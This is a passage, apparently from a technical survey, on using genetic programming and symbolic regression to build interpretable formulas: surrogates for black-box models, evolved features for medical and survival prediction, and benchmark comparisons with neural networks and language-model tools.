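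One proposal uses a formula's derivatives to measure how sensitive the prediction is to each input. This works for a smooth network, but a random forest's output changes in steps and is flat in between. For a forest, the derivatives describe a trend across many steps, and a small change in an input may not change its prediction at all.

### One formula for the whole model

Evans, Xue and Zhang (2019), in *What's inside the black-box?*, use multi-objective genetic programming to evolve a single tree that imitates an entire classifier. They approximated neural networks with 200 layers and ensembles of 500 trees. The evolved trees were far simpler than the models earlier methods produced and reproduced the original predictions about as well. According to *XAI*, a copy of the project's code repository, the search uses only the black box's predictions, not the true labels. The program keeps the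 tree on the Pareto front that matches those predictions best. This is by definition also the most complex tree on the front, so a user who wants a simpler explanation has to look at the others.

Abroshan, Mishra and Khalili (2023), in *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions*, start from a theorem by the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. It states that any continuous function of several variables can be built from addition and functions of one variable:

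g(x₁, …, x_d) = Σᵢ gᵢ(Σⱼ gᵢⱼ(xⱼ))

A product, for example, can be written using only addition and functions of one variable: x₁·x₂ = ½(x₁ + x₂)² − ½x₁² − ½x₂². The theorem uses 2d + 1 outer functions gᵢ. Abroshan and colleagues use fewer and connect each to only some of the inputs. They choose every function from five adjustable families: cubic polynomials, exponentials, sines, logarithms and a type of fraction. Genetic programming selects the connections and families, while gradient descent tunes the numbers in each function, such as b and c in a·sin(bx + c).

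They tested the method on the yacht data with a neural network and a support vector machine. The table gives the average R² over five splits.

| Comparison | Neural network | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| Black box with true values | 0.703 | 0.781 |
| Formula with black box | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| Formula with true values | 0.709 | 0.829 |

The formula meant to explain the support vector machine predicted resistance better than the model itself. Abroshan and colleagues suggest that the black-box models had overfitted. A formula that does not reproduce a model's mistakes can predict better, but anyone using it to check the model will not see those mistakes.

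High fidelity did not guarantee the right form either. For the known function e^(−3x₀ + x₁), the method reached an R² of 0.996 with

0.854·exp(−2.438·sin(1.371x₀ − 0.0318) + 0.684x₁/(0.016x₁² + 0.204x₁ + 0.426))

Abroshan and colleagues count this as a correct identification because the outer function is an exponential. But the formula replaces −3x₀ with a sine, which eventually rises again as x₀ increases. At x₀ = 2 and x₁ = 0, the true value is 0.0025 and the formula gives 0.31.

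### Different formulas with equal fit

The functions x, sin x and tanh x are almost the same close to zero. Between −0.1 and 0.1 they never differ by more than 0.0004, so a local search could return any of them, but at x = 3 their values are 3, 0.14 and 0.995. A wider neighborhood would separate them, but it would also include behavior that has little to do with the case being explained, and no single width is correct in general.

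The SymTorch tutorial contains a real example. It trains a network to separate two interlocking spirals of points, then explains its decision at (8.23, 3.42) with 50 real neighbors and 10,000 sampled points. The candidates include these two rules for the same class:

x₀ > 5.84

x₀·(0.049·cos x₁ + 0.540) > 2.907

The loss is about 0.00000004 for the first rule and zero for the second. Only the second rule uses x₁, which appears inside a cosine, and the two rules give opposite answers at (5.4, 0). PySR picks the second because a loss of zero gives it an infinite score. But about 99.94% of the points, by weight, were on one side of the boundary, so very few points determined the boundary's shape.

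Linear explanations are unstable too. *Sparse and Faithful Local Explanations with Piecewise Linear Surrogates* (2026) attributes LIME's instability to its assumption of linear effects and to how it selects inputs, a step separate from fitting. Evolved formulas can represent curves, but the random search adds another source of instability, as the five force laws from one orbit model showed. Neither Ferreira and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues report how much a formula changes when they repeat the sampling and search for the same case, so their scores measure fidelity but not stability.

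A user can check stability by repeating the search with new samples and random seeds. Finding the same inputs repeatedly, with effects in the same direction, is more informative than finding one well-fitting formula. Comparing the formulas' predictions also helps, since two formulas that look different may be nearly equivalent. Sijben and colleagues search for several good formulas so that experts can reject implausible ones. This is risky when the formula is meant to explain a network, because the one an expert finds most plausible may not be the closest to the network.

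### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and others making high-stakes decisions should use models that are readable from the start. An explanation cannot match a black box everywhere, she writes, because a perfect match would make the black box unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time, which is almost exactly GPX's average in classification, is wrong 10% of the time, and the user cannot tell when.

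Even perfect agreement between a surrogate and a model would not show how the model works, because the surrogate can use inputs that the model never receives. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through the correlation of race with age and criminal history.

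She also has practical objections. An explanation gives engineers a second model to troubleshoot. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, and if 1% of them were mistyped, about 73% of forms would contain at least one error. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is, an omission that a judge could see at once in a readable model but may not know about in a secret one.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful inputs. Three rules based on age and past crimes predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS did. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team correct the data, which improved predictions much more. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement*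 makes the same argument for health care and adds that existing investment in black boxes encourages companies to market explanations as a substitute for readable models.

### Replies

One reply is that a good readable model may not exist. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* points out that simple models cannot adequately describe many real problems. It cites Watson and colleagues, who argue that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best average health outcomes, even if it is opaque. Their argument is strong where a black box has been shown to improve outcomes, but much weaker if nobody has seriously tried to build a readable alternative. Rudin wrote that she had not yet met a high-stakes problem that required a black box.

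Zhou and colleagues argue that an explanation can be useful without capturing everything a model does, for example by showing that the model relies on a false pattern. Rudin partly agrees, since she proposes calling such approximations "summaries of predictions". They disagree mostly about how people may use these approximations. An engineer can use a rough formula to decide where to look for a fault, but it isn't good enough to explain to a defendant why a court denied bail.

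Abroshan and colleagues add that users may have no choice, because they may be asked to explain a particular black box or privacy rules may keep the training data from them. They can still query the black box with as many artificial inputs as they like.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, dispute the idea that readable models explain themselves. They define an explanation as a smallest set of inputs that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. In one of their decision trees, which has five yes-or-no inputs, two inputs guarantee the prediction for one case, but someone who follows the tree's branches may also list inputs that make no difference. The same can happen with a formula. Suppose a model raises an alarm if 3a + b + c > 2, where each input is 0 or 1. For a patient with all three risk factors, a alone guarantees the alarm, but a reader might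 tell the patient that all three caused it.

### When the formula computes the output

Rudin's objection about fidelity does not apply when the formula itself produces the decision, whether engineers swapped it into a network or never used a network, because there is no second model for it to disagree with. If race is not in the formula, the formula does not use race directly, although other inputs may act as proxies for it. In a hybrid model such as MultiFIX, this applies only to the symbolic parts. The image network is still explained with heat maps, which Rudin also criticizes.

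Instability also has different consequences when a formula explains a black box than when it replaces one. If ten searches give ten different formulas for the same black box, at least nine misdescribe its calculation in some way. But if a hospital deploys one of the ten instead of the black box, that formula is exactly how the hospital computes its estimates. The other nine still show that the data did not single out one formula, so the hospital should not treat the form of its formula as a medical discovery. Patients near a threshold could also get a different decision from an equally accurate formula.

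Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's objection still applies fully, since a formula that replaces a sub-network can contain redundant terms just as easily as one that only explains it. Long formulas may even need surrogate models to explain them. Mei and colleagues' survey includes work that explains evolved models with simpler ones, such as linear models. Rudin's objections also apply to those explanations.

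## Evolving features and whole models directly from data

Genetic programming can also work on the original data, with no trained network to imitate. It can evolve the whole model, or it can evolve a few short formulas, called features, that a standard learner such as linear or logistic regression combines into a prediction. The second approach is called feature construction.

### How one ratio can separate two classes

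Suppose an engineer wants to predict whether a braking car will hit an obstacle. The inputs are the car's speed v, in meters per second, and its distance d from the obstacle, in meters. Six test drives gave these results:

| v | d | Outcome | v²/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | hit | 20.0 |
| 30 | 48 | hit | 18.8 |
| 40 | 90 | hit | 17.8 |
| 30 | 60 | stopped | 15.0 |
| 20 | 28 | stopped | 14.3 |
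| 10 | 8 | stopped | 12.5 |

The evolved feature v·v/d, which has five nodes, separates the two outcomes perfectly at a threshold of 16. No weighted sum of v and d can separate them, because on a graph of distance against speed, the car that stopped from 20 m/s lies inside the triangle formed by the three that hit the obstacle. Stopping from speed v within distance d requires a deceleration of v²/(2d), so the threshold implies that these cars can brake at about 8 m/s².

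Logistic regression turns the feature into a probability:

P(hit) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·v²/d))

The learner finds a and b, so the search only has to find the ratio. The program scores each candidate feature by cross-validation. It trains the learner on part of the data, measures the error on the rest, and repeats this until every part has been used once for testing. The average error is the candidate's fitness. This makes it harder for a feature to score well by fitting noise, but the program has to train the learner several times for every candidate.

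### Two small features in place of all the inputs

In *On Explaining Machine Learning Models by Evolving Crucial and Compact Features*, Virgolin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2019) tested whether two small features can replace all the original inputs. They evolved the first feature, kept it fixed, and then evolved a second one to work alongside it. Each feature could contain only original inputs and constants, because including other features would have made it harder to read.

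They used GP-GOMEA with templates of 7 or 31 nodes on ten classification and ten regression datasets. The learners included naive Bayes, which treats the inputs as independent within each class, and XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees. The table compares each learner using two evolved features of up to 31 nodes with the same learner using all the inputs. It gives the number of datasets on which the learner did significantly better, about as well, or significantly worse with the two features.

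| Learner | Classification (better / equal / worse) | Regression (better / equal / worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 8 / 1 / 1 | – |
| Linear regression | – | 7 / 1 / 2 |
| Support vector machine | 2 / 2 / 6 | 5 / 2 / 3 |
| Random forest | 1 / 1 / 8 | 4 / 2 / 4 |
| XGBoost | 0 / 4 / 6 | 0 / 3 / 7 |

Two features were at least as good as all the inputs in 43 of 80 comparisons, and in 40 with the 7-node template. The simple learners gained most because they cannot combine inputs nonlinearly. Random forests and XGBoost already do that, so for them using only the two features mostly lost information.

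Some of the gains were large. On the concrete data, the R² of linear regression rose from 0.59 with all the inputs to 0.76 with two 7-node features. On the yacht data, the R² of a support vector machine rose from 0.85 to 0.98. A support vector machine is normally hard to interpret, but with two features, a single three-dimensional plot shows its prediction for every combination of their values.

A feature is easy to misread without the learner's coefficients. One of the features for concrete strength was

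water − cement + 932.2/√(1 + age²)

Concrete gains strength as it ages and loses strength with extra water, but Virgolin and colleagues conclude from the feature that aging weakens concrete and that using more water than cement strengthens it. The feature would fit the facts if linear regression gave it a negative coefficient, which it probably did.

Feature construction also helped with a dataset with far more inputs than examples, which had 20,531 gene measurements for each of 801 samples. Naive Bayes with all the inputs fitted the training data perfectly but did much worse on new data. Two evolved features, which used only a small fraction of the genes, gave better predictions.

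Without a size limit, standard genetic programming did slightly better with the simple learners, but its features were five to ten times as large. Under the same limits, GP-GOMEA was significantly better than standard genetic programming only for regression with 7-node features. Random search was worse than both, but only slightly when the learner was a random forest or XGBoost. Evolving five features took eight seconds with linear regression on the smallest regression dataset and 34 hours with a random forest on the largest.

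### FEAT and its use in medicine

Evolving features one at a time can miss a pair that is useful only in combination. FEAT, the feature engineering automation tool, evolves whole sets of features instead. *Learning concise representations for regression by evolving networks of trees* (La Cava, Singh and colleagues, 2018) describes the original version. Each candidate is a set of trees, and a linear model combines their outputs. Gradient descent tunes the weights inside the trees.

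FEAT uses the linear model's coefficients to set each feature's chance of mutation. When this feedback is at full strength, the chance is proportional to e^(1 − bᵢ), where bᵢ is the absolute value of feature i's coefficient divided by the sum of the absolute values for all the features. For three features with bᵢ values of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the chances are 22%, 37% and 41%. The search is therefore more likely to mutate features that contribute little, but it can still change the important ones.

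La Cava and colleagues compared FEAT with five other methods on 100 regression problems. FEAT and XGBoost predicted best, with no significant difference between them, and FEAT's models were 100 to 10,000 times smaller than those of the other nonlinear methods. But FEAT's features were often strongly correlated, which makes individual coefficients hard to interpret. Adding a penalty for correlation to the search did not help.

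In *A flexible symbolic regression method for constructing interpretable clinical prediction models*, La Cava, Lee and colleagues (2023) adapted FEAT to health records. One task was to find patients whose blood pressure stays high despite several drugs. Some of them have primary aldosteronism, a treatable hormonal disorder that doctors often miss. The team trained models on 899 patients and tested them on 300 others, using diagnoses from a manual review of each patient's records. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, for which random guessing would score about 0.24.

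| Method | Score | Model size |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.24 | 67 |
| Logistic regression, few inputs favored | 0.74 | 130 |
| Logistic regression, all inputs | 0.78 | 331 |
| FEAT | 0.78 | 11 |
| Random forest | 0.90 | 119,760 |

La Cava and colleagues consider the random forest's advantage small enough to give up for a readable model. They cite cross-validation scores of 0.75 for the random forest and 0.69 for FEAT, but the gap was twice as large on the test patients.

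FEAT's model adds up six terms. The risk is higher if the patient

- had more than one visit while on three or more blood pressure drugs,
- has an average systolic pressure above 128.6,
- had at least 1.25 visits in a typical year while on four or more drugs,
- has more than 40 mentions of hypertension in the clinical notes, or
- has ever had a blood calcium level above 10.1.

The sixth term lowers the risk if the yearly number of visits while on two drugs varies a lot. Among randomly chosen test patients, the model found 62% of those with the condition, and an estimated 70% of the patients it flagged would have it.

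The calcium rule surprised the team. They found that high calcium was more common in patients who had taken thiazide diuretics, a type of blood pressure drug, for longer. The rule may detect intensive treatment rather than a cause of high blood pressure. A doctor can investigate such a rule because it is a separate, visible term.

The thresholds are harder to justify, since nothing special happens at a pressure of 128.6. La Cava and colleagues suggest biasing the search toward familiar values such as 130. *Auditable unit-aware thresholds in symbolic regression via logistic-gated operators* similarly argues that doctors and regulators may need to compare a model's thresholds with clinical guidelines. Experts also designed some of the inputs, including the number of visits while on three drugs, so FEAT did not build these medical concepts from raw records.

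La Cava and colleagues then tested FEAT on 25 diagnosis tasks from intensive care, without inputs designed by experts. They measured how often a model ranks a random patient with the diagnosis above a random patient without it. With ten features, FEAT averaged 0.72 and logistic regression scored 0.68. Logistic regression with 100 features matched FEAT's 0.72. A neural network that reads the measurements as time series scored 0.77, but it was about 10,000 times larger than FEAT's model. The team say the blood pressure model needs more refinement and validation before doctors use it.

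### Which learner to attach

A more powerful learner can make the search easier, but it may leave less of the model in the readable formula. *Relocating Nonlinearity* measures this on problems with an exactly known order of nonlinearity, which is the lowest polynomial degree that reproduces a function.

Its main test problem is parity. Each input is −1 or 1, and the target is the product of k of the inputs, which has order k. With four relevant inputs, the product depends only on their sum:

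| Inputs equal to −1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Product | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

If the learner is a decision tree, genetic programming only has to evolve the sum, which has order 1, because the tree can learn which sums go with which product. Linear regression can only compute a·f + b from a feature f, and that has the same order as f, so the feature must have order 4 to reproduce the target.

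In the experiments, each candidate was a single feature of at most 30 nodes. There were eight inputs, so the search also had to find which ones mattered. The table shows how many of 30 runs classified all the held-out cases correctly, and the median order of the features in those runs.

| Order of target | No learner | Linear regression | Decision tree | Feature's order, linear | Feature's order, decision tree |
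|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 14 | 28 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 22 | 6 | 3 |

With linear regression, every successful run on parity produced a feature of the target's full order. Some targets don't require such a feature, because classification only requires the correct sign. On five random targets of order 4, linear regression often succeeded with features of order 2 or 3.

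A powerful learner does not always help. In the 11-input multiplexer, three inputs determine which of the other eight is the answer. Its order is only 4, but no learner solved it from a single evolved feature in any of 30 runs. An ordinary decision tree with access to all 11 inputs was right 99.9% of the time. The obstacle was reducing all the inputs to one number. This also hurt accuracy on the airfoil noise data, where a random forest had an R² of 0.70 with one evolved feature and 0.93 with the original inputs. For yacht resistance, though, one feature raised the R² of linear regression from 0.63 to 0.98.

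*Relocating Nonlinearity* therefore recommends two quick checks before the search. Fitting polynomials of increasing degree estimates the target's order, and fitting several learners to the original inputs shows whether an evolved feature is needed.

The study also tracked how well the features predicted without their learner. On four-input parity with a random forest, the accuracy of the best feature alone fell from 0.71 to 0.39 during the search, while accuracy with the forest included rose to 1. This gap widened in 44 of 63 pairings of problem and learner and closed in only four. This is a reason to choose a linear learner like FEAT's when the aim is a readable model, because the formulas then have to contain all the nonlinearity.

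### Survival models that doctors can choose from

Survival analysis predicts the time until an event such as death. Many patients leave a study or reach its end before the event happens, so researchers know only that they survived up to a certain date. These patients are called censored.

The usual score, the concordance index, compares patients in pairs. It uses only the pairs in which it is clear who had the event first:

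C = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ · pairs with equal predicted risk) / usable pairs

A pair is correctly ordered if the patient who had the event first has the higher predicted risk. Take these four patients:

| Patient | Last known status | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | died after 2 years | 0.9 |
| B | died after 4 years | 0.4 |
| C | left the study alive after 3 years | 0.7 |
| D | alive after 6 years | 0.5 |

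A died first, so the pairs A–B, A–C and A–D are usable, as is B–D. B–C and C–D are not, because nobody knows how long C lived. The model orders three of the four usable pairs correctly and gets B–D wrong, so the index is 0.75. A perfect order gives 1 and random guessing about 0.5. The index measures only the order, so a model that predicts far too many deaths can still score 1.

Schlender, Romme and colleagues (2025), in *PISA*, use this index as one objective of a GP-GOMEA search and the total size of the features as the other. PISA evolves up to three features together, each with at most 15 nodes. A standard survival model then combines them. One option is Cox regression, which calculates a patient's risk at time t as

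h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + β₃f₃)

where h₀ is a baseline risk shared by all patients and the f's are the features. This assumes that the ratio between two patients' risks never changes. The other option, a survival tree with at most three levels of questions, does not need that assumption.

The index can vary a lot with the choice of patients, so PISA scores each candidate on 25 different splits of the data. It repeats the whole search 30 times, keeps the models that no other model clearly beats, and turns each one into a flowchart that assigns patients to risk groups. Doctors can then choose a model by its size and accuracy, or consider only models that use a certain input.

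Schlender and colleagues built breast cancer models from data on 1,546 Dutch patients and tested them on almost 700 German patients. The evolved features worked better than the original inputs in both Cox regression and survival trees. The Cox versions did about as well as DeepSurv, which replaces the weighted sum in Cox regression with a neural network, and the survival trees matched ordinary Cox regression. The best flowcharts had an index of 0.688 for Cox regression and 0.671 for a survival tree. These numbers are somewhat optimistic because the flowcharts were chosen by their results on the German patients. On a second public dataset, of seriously ill hospital patients, PISA did worse than the best existing methods, which used more complex operators.

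The flowchart for the survival tree uses the level of progesterone receptors in the tumor and this score:

(ER ≤ age) + size² + nodes + menopause − 2·hormone

ER is the level of estrogen receptors, and the comparison counts as 1 if it is true. Size is a category from 0 to 2, nodes is the number of affected lymph nodes, and the last two inputs are 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A 60-year-old patient past menopause with an ER of 20, a tumor in category 1 and three affected nodes has a score of 1 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 6. Hormone therapy would lower it to 4, as would having two fewer affected nodes. Most of this is easy to follow, but comparing a receptor level with an age in years has no obvious medical meaning.

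The team also repeated one of their own department's studies, on cancer that had spread to the spine. PISA found the same main risk factors, and its flowcharts had a higher index than the one the earlier researchers made by hand. PISA's flowcharts also had five to eight risk groups instead of four, which means fewer ties and may explain part of the gain.

One of the features for this problem was

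((brain − favorable) − visceral)²

where each input is 0 or 1. "Brain" and "visceral" mean that the cancer has spread to the brain or to internal organs, and "favorable" describes the patient's clinical profile. For patients without a favorable profile, the feature is 1 if the cancer has spread to one of the two places and 0 if it has spread to both or neither. The model therefore treats the sickest patients like those with no spread at all. Schlender and colleagues noticed this and blame a lack of data, since very few patients had both. A doctor who notices it can pick another model from the set.

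The formula does not match their flowchart for patients with a favorable profile. The flowchart treats spread to the brain alone and spread to internal organs alone as equivalent, but the formula gives 0 for the first and 4 for the second, so either the formula or the flowchart must contain an error.

### Formulas for reducing dimensions

Methods such as t-SNE turn data with hundreds of inputs into a few coordinates, called an embedding, and try to keep similar cases close together. They return the coordinates without a formula, so users cannot see how the inputs produced them. *Genetic Programming for Explainable Manifold Learning* (Cravens, Lensen and colleagues, 2024) presents GP-EMaL, which evolves one expression tree to compute each coordinate.

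The search does not use class labels. For each data point, it ranks all the others by distance, once with the original inputs and once in the embedding, and calculates the correlation r between the two rankings. The error is the average of (1 − r)/2, which is 0 if every ranking stays the same. The second objective is a complexity measure that weights functions such as the sigmoid heavily and penalizes lopsided trees. If the two branches below a node differ in size by three nodes, the penalty is 2³ − 1 = 7.

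Cravens and colleagues tested the embeddings by training a random forest to classify cases from the coordinates alone. They compared GP-EMaL with an earlier method, GP-MaL-MO, which limits only the number of trees. These are typical results on COIL20, a set of 1,440 pictures of 20 objects with 1,024 pixels each:

| | GP-EMaL | GP-MaL-MO |
|---|---|---|
| Trees | 20 | 29 |
| Nodes in the largest tree | 7 | 31 |
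| Accuracy | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The simpler trees led to about six times as many errors. On easier datasets, GP-EMaL matched the earlier method with much smaller trees. On the hardest, Isolet, it scored about ten percentage points below a random forest that used all 617 inputs. GP-MaL-MO could match the random forest, but only with about 1,000 nodes.

Even the small trees explain only part of the result for COIL20. Their inputs are single pixels, which mean little, and nobody can picture a space with 20 dimensions. The random forest that makes the final decision is not readable either. The trees are more useful when the inputs are meaningful, as in the wine and skin disease datasets, where a few nodes often gave an accuracy above 80%. Cravens and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand the trees.

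### Learning from data or from a trained network

A formula learned directly from data cannot inherit a network's mistakes, and the search can optimize the actual goal. For example, the concordance index changes in jumps as patients swap places in the ranking, so ordinary network training has no slope to follow, but genetic programming does not need one. Direct learning also avoids unnecessary complexity. Zhou and colleagues argue that using a complex model on a simple problem is a mistake in model choice, which should be fixed by choosing a simpler model rather than by explaining the complex one.

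But a trained network can make the search easier by supplying extra data points and the intermediate values that let researchers search for each part of a law separately, as in the physics examples. A direct search has only the original data, including the noise. Schlender and colleagues acknowledge that PISA has no specific protection against overfitting during the search. Direct learning also suits images poorly, so Virgolin and colleagues left them out of their tests.

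The breast cancer study comes closest to comparing the two approaches. CoxKAN trains a network made of adjustable curves and fits a formula to each curve. Schlender and colleagues object that this may not give the best formula for the survival data, because the formulas are fitted to the curves and not to survival itself. Yet CoxKAN did better than most of PISA's models, and only some of those based on Cox regression equaled or beat it. The two methods also differ in their operators and size limits, so the result does not show that CoxKAN did better because it learned from a network. A fair test would run the same search twice, once on the patients' outcomes and once on a network's predictions for the same patients.

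## How evolved formulas compare with neural networks

Neural networks compete with genetic programming in two ways. Ordinary networks predict the answer directly without producing a formula, while others, including language models, write formulas. The main public benchmarks now cover only tools that produce formulas, so the evidence on how ordinary networks compare comes mostly from an older benchmark and from individual applications.

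### The first large benchmark

A 2018 study compared only four symbolic regression tools. *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance* (La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2021) compared 14, along with seven other machine learning methods, on 252 datasets in the benchmark known as SRBench. All 21 methods ran ten times on each of the 122 datasets with no known underlying formula, with up to 500,000 evaluations or 48 hours per training run. The other 130 datasets came from known equations, mostly from physics. Only the 14 symbolic tools ran on them, with up to a million evaluations or eight hours.

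On the datasets without a known formula, Operon was the most accurate of the 21 methods. GP-GOMEA came seventh, and an ordinary neural network came 18th. When La Cava and colleagues ranked methods by both accuracy and model size, Operon, GP-GOMEA and DSR were on the Pareto front.

The network's low position is weak evidence about networks in general, because all the datasets were tables of numbers rather than images or text. About half of the datasets without a known formula were also variations of a single artificial family, the Friedman datasets, which Aldeia and colleagues say biased the results. The reported sizes may not be comparable either, because SRBench let each tool report its own measure of complexity. *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025) therefore counts the nodes of the simplified formulas.

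### The 2025 and 2026 benchmarks

The 2025 edition of *SRBench*, by Aldeia and colleagues, is still the current one, and Cava Lab recommends it over the 2021 tables on its *SRBench* page. It tests 25 symbolic tools but no ordinary neural networks. Aldeia and colleagues kept 12 of the old datasets, after excluding those that were easy for every tool or for linear regression, and added 12 small scientific ones. Each tool had six hours to tune its settings and one hour to train, on a single processor core.

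Each tool's score on the 12 older datasets equals the average of its best R² values, with negative values counted as zero. Brush, GP-GOMEA and GPZGD were among the highest scorers. All three use genetic programming and tune constants during the search.

*SymbolicArena* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 tools on 50 problems with known formulas, chosen to represent a collection of 664. Each run had three hours. The accuracy score runs from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale, where seven points correspond to roughly a tenfold change in error. The last column shows how closely a formula matches the true one.

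| Tool | Type of search | Accuracy within the training range | Accuracy outside it | Match with the true formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iMCTS | tree search | 78 | 73 | 42 |
| PySR | genetic programming | 70 | 66 | 45 |
| uDSR | neural and genetic | 65 | 56 | 41 |
| FePySR | hybrid | 60 | 55 | 48 |
| E2ESR | transformer | 57 | 42 | 30 |
| LLM-SR | language model | 43 | 33 | 36 |
| Operon | genetic programming | 39 | 31 | 25 |

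GP-GOMEA did not take part. The scoring probably contributed to Operon's fall from first place in 2021. On this scale, reducing an error from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² counts as much as reducing it from 1 to 10⁻⁶. That suits noise-free equations, but noisy medical or engineering data rarely allow errors anywhere near that small.

LLM-SR's position is also surprising, because it had far lower errors than PySR in the tests by Rossetti and colleagues. But the two studies gave the tools very different budgets. Rossetti and colleagues limited PySR, Operon and GP-GOMEA to 1,000 evaluations per run, which is about as many formulas as their own language model wrote and a tiny fraction of the number PySR tries by default. Their results therefore show that a language model can find more accurate formulas in the same number of tries. Zhang and colleagues instead gave every tool the same amount of time, and PySR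 was well ahead.

A tool that ranks well in a general benchmark may still perform poorly in a particular field. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* describes a test of 12 tools on 28 cosmology datasets, in which most of the tools performed poorly.

### What it means to recover a formula

The 2021 benchmark counts a formula as recovered if the tool's result differs from the true formula only by an added constant or a constant factor. If the true formula is x² + 1, then x² − 4 and 3x² + 3 both count. The formula x² + 0.01x + 1 does not, although its predictions are almost the same for small x.

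On data without noise, AIFeynman, a tool designed for physics equations, recovered 53% of the formulas and GP-GOMEA recovered 27%. Operon predicted accurately but seldom recovered the formulas. With noise, several tools performed about equally well.

Recovery benchmarks test whether a search can find a particular short formula when one exists. They don't show how useful a tool is when there may be no such formula, as with most medical data. Testing on well-known equations can also give an advantage to tools built around them and to language models that have seen them in training.

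How researchers prepare the data also matters. In the 2025 edition, only one tool, ITEA, recovered any of the laws of physics and astronomy. The one it recovered was Leavitt's law, which relates the brightness of certain stars to the period P of their pulsation. ITEA's result was −0.94·log P, with a reported size of three nodes. That size implies that the input was already log P, so the recovered law was a straight line.

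One likely reason for the poor results is that Aldeia and colleagues standardized the data, shifting and rescaling each variable. A straight line keeps its form, but other laws become longer. Newton's law of gravitation, G·m₁·m₂/r², has nine nodes when r² is written as r·r. In standardized variables it becomes

k·(z₁ + c₁)·(z₂ + c₂)/(z₃ + c₃)² − d

which has 19 nodes and five different constants. PySR did much better on similar laws in Cranmer's test, though it also had eight cores instead of one.

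A high R² can hide a complete failure to find the law. The 2025 formula closest to Newton's law was

0.34·m₁/(0.83·m₂ − 0.09/m₁) + 1.13

The formula had an R² of 0.90 but does not contain the distance. The dataset has only 30 points, about eight of them for testing, and the comparison used the best results of 30 runs. With so few points and so many attempts, a wrong formula can score well by luck.

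Recovery of the true formula was still far from reliable in 2026. Zhang and colleagues' matching score gives a formula 100 if it is equivalent to the true one and at most 50 otherwise. FePySR had the highest average, 48, so it recovered the true formula in fewer than half of its runs.

### Cloud cover in climate models

Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells that are too large to contain individual clouds, so they need a rule for how much of each cell is cloudy. Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, searched for such a rule using the output of much finer simulations. They compared neural networks, simpler models and formulas from PySR on a single Pareto front of error and complexity. Their preferred formula has 11 adjustable constants and an R² of 0.94, close to that of the networks. It also adapted to a dataset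 based on real weather observations better than the other models on the front did.

A formula that predicts stored data well may not work well inside a climate model, because small errors can feed back into the simulated weather. Grundner and colleagues tested a formula inside a climate model in 2025. After they tuned the combined model to satellite data, it had smaller errors in cloud cover and remained stable over 20 simulated years and when sea surfaces were 4 °C warmer.

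### A transistor model

The comparison is more direct in Balamurali and colleagues' transistor model, because the formula and the network both correct the standard estimate of how easily charge moves, within the same equations. The table gives the average relative error on held-out data. The counts of weights and offsets assume that both hidden layers have the same width.

| Correction | Size | Error |
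|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70.33% |
| Network with 8 units per layer | 129 weights and offsets | 14.11% |
| Formula | complexity 15 | 12.38% |
| Network with 16 units per layer | 385 weights and offsets | 11.70% |
| Network with 64 units per layer | 4,609 weights and offsets | 11.01% |

Compared with the largest network, the formula looks like an enormous saving, but most of that network was unnecessary. A network with less than a tenth as many weights was nearly as accurate. The formula still did better than the smallest network, and it is short enough to print:

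√(μ² + 10⁻⁶) · [V_d/(1.2·T²) − ln(T + 0.065/(V_g/1.2 + 0.072))]

Here μ is the standard estimate, T is the temperature divided by 300 kelvins, and V_d and V_g are the drain and gate voltages. An engineer can see that the part in brackets falls as the temperature rises and that the formula leaves out the number of fins in the transistor, which is one of the network's inputs. Balamurali and colleagues suggest physical reasons for the terms but warn that the fit alone cannot confirm them.

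The difference in accuracy between the formula and the largest network may be partly due to chance. When the team retrained the network on half of the data, its error fell from 11.01% to 10.40%, so changes of about half a percentage point probably mean little.

A network without the physical equations had an average relative error of about 20 million percent and predicted a current of 38.6 milliamperes at zero voltage, where there should be none. It is a poor benchmark for neural networks because always predicting zero would have been more accurate. Its typical error was 5.5 milliamperes, while the currents in the data reach only about 1 milliampere.

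### Controllers with memory

A controller repeatedly reads its sensors and selects an action, such as how much coolant to send to a chemical reactor. It may need memory if the sensors do not measure everything relevant to that choice. For example, if a sensor measures only an object's position, the controller needs more than one reading to calculate the object's speed.

de Vries, Keemink and van Gerven (2024), in *Discovering Continuous-Time Memory-Based Symbolic Policies using Genetic Programming*, evolved controllers in which the memory consists of variables that change over time. The program evolves one formula for how fast each memory variable changes and another for the control signal. To push an oscillating mass to a target position x* when the speed is hidden, the best controller was

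u = 0.45·(a₁ + x*)

ȧ₁ = 2a₂ − u + x*

ȧ₂ = −a₂ − 0.99u + y

where u is the force, y is the measured position, and a₁ and a₂ are the memory variables. The best formula without memory was u = 0.75x* − 0.11, which ignores the measured position altogether, and its penalty was 14 times as high.

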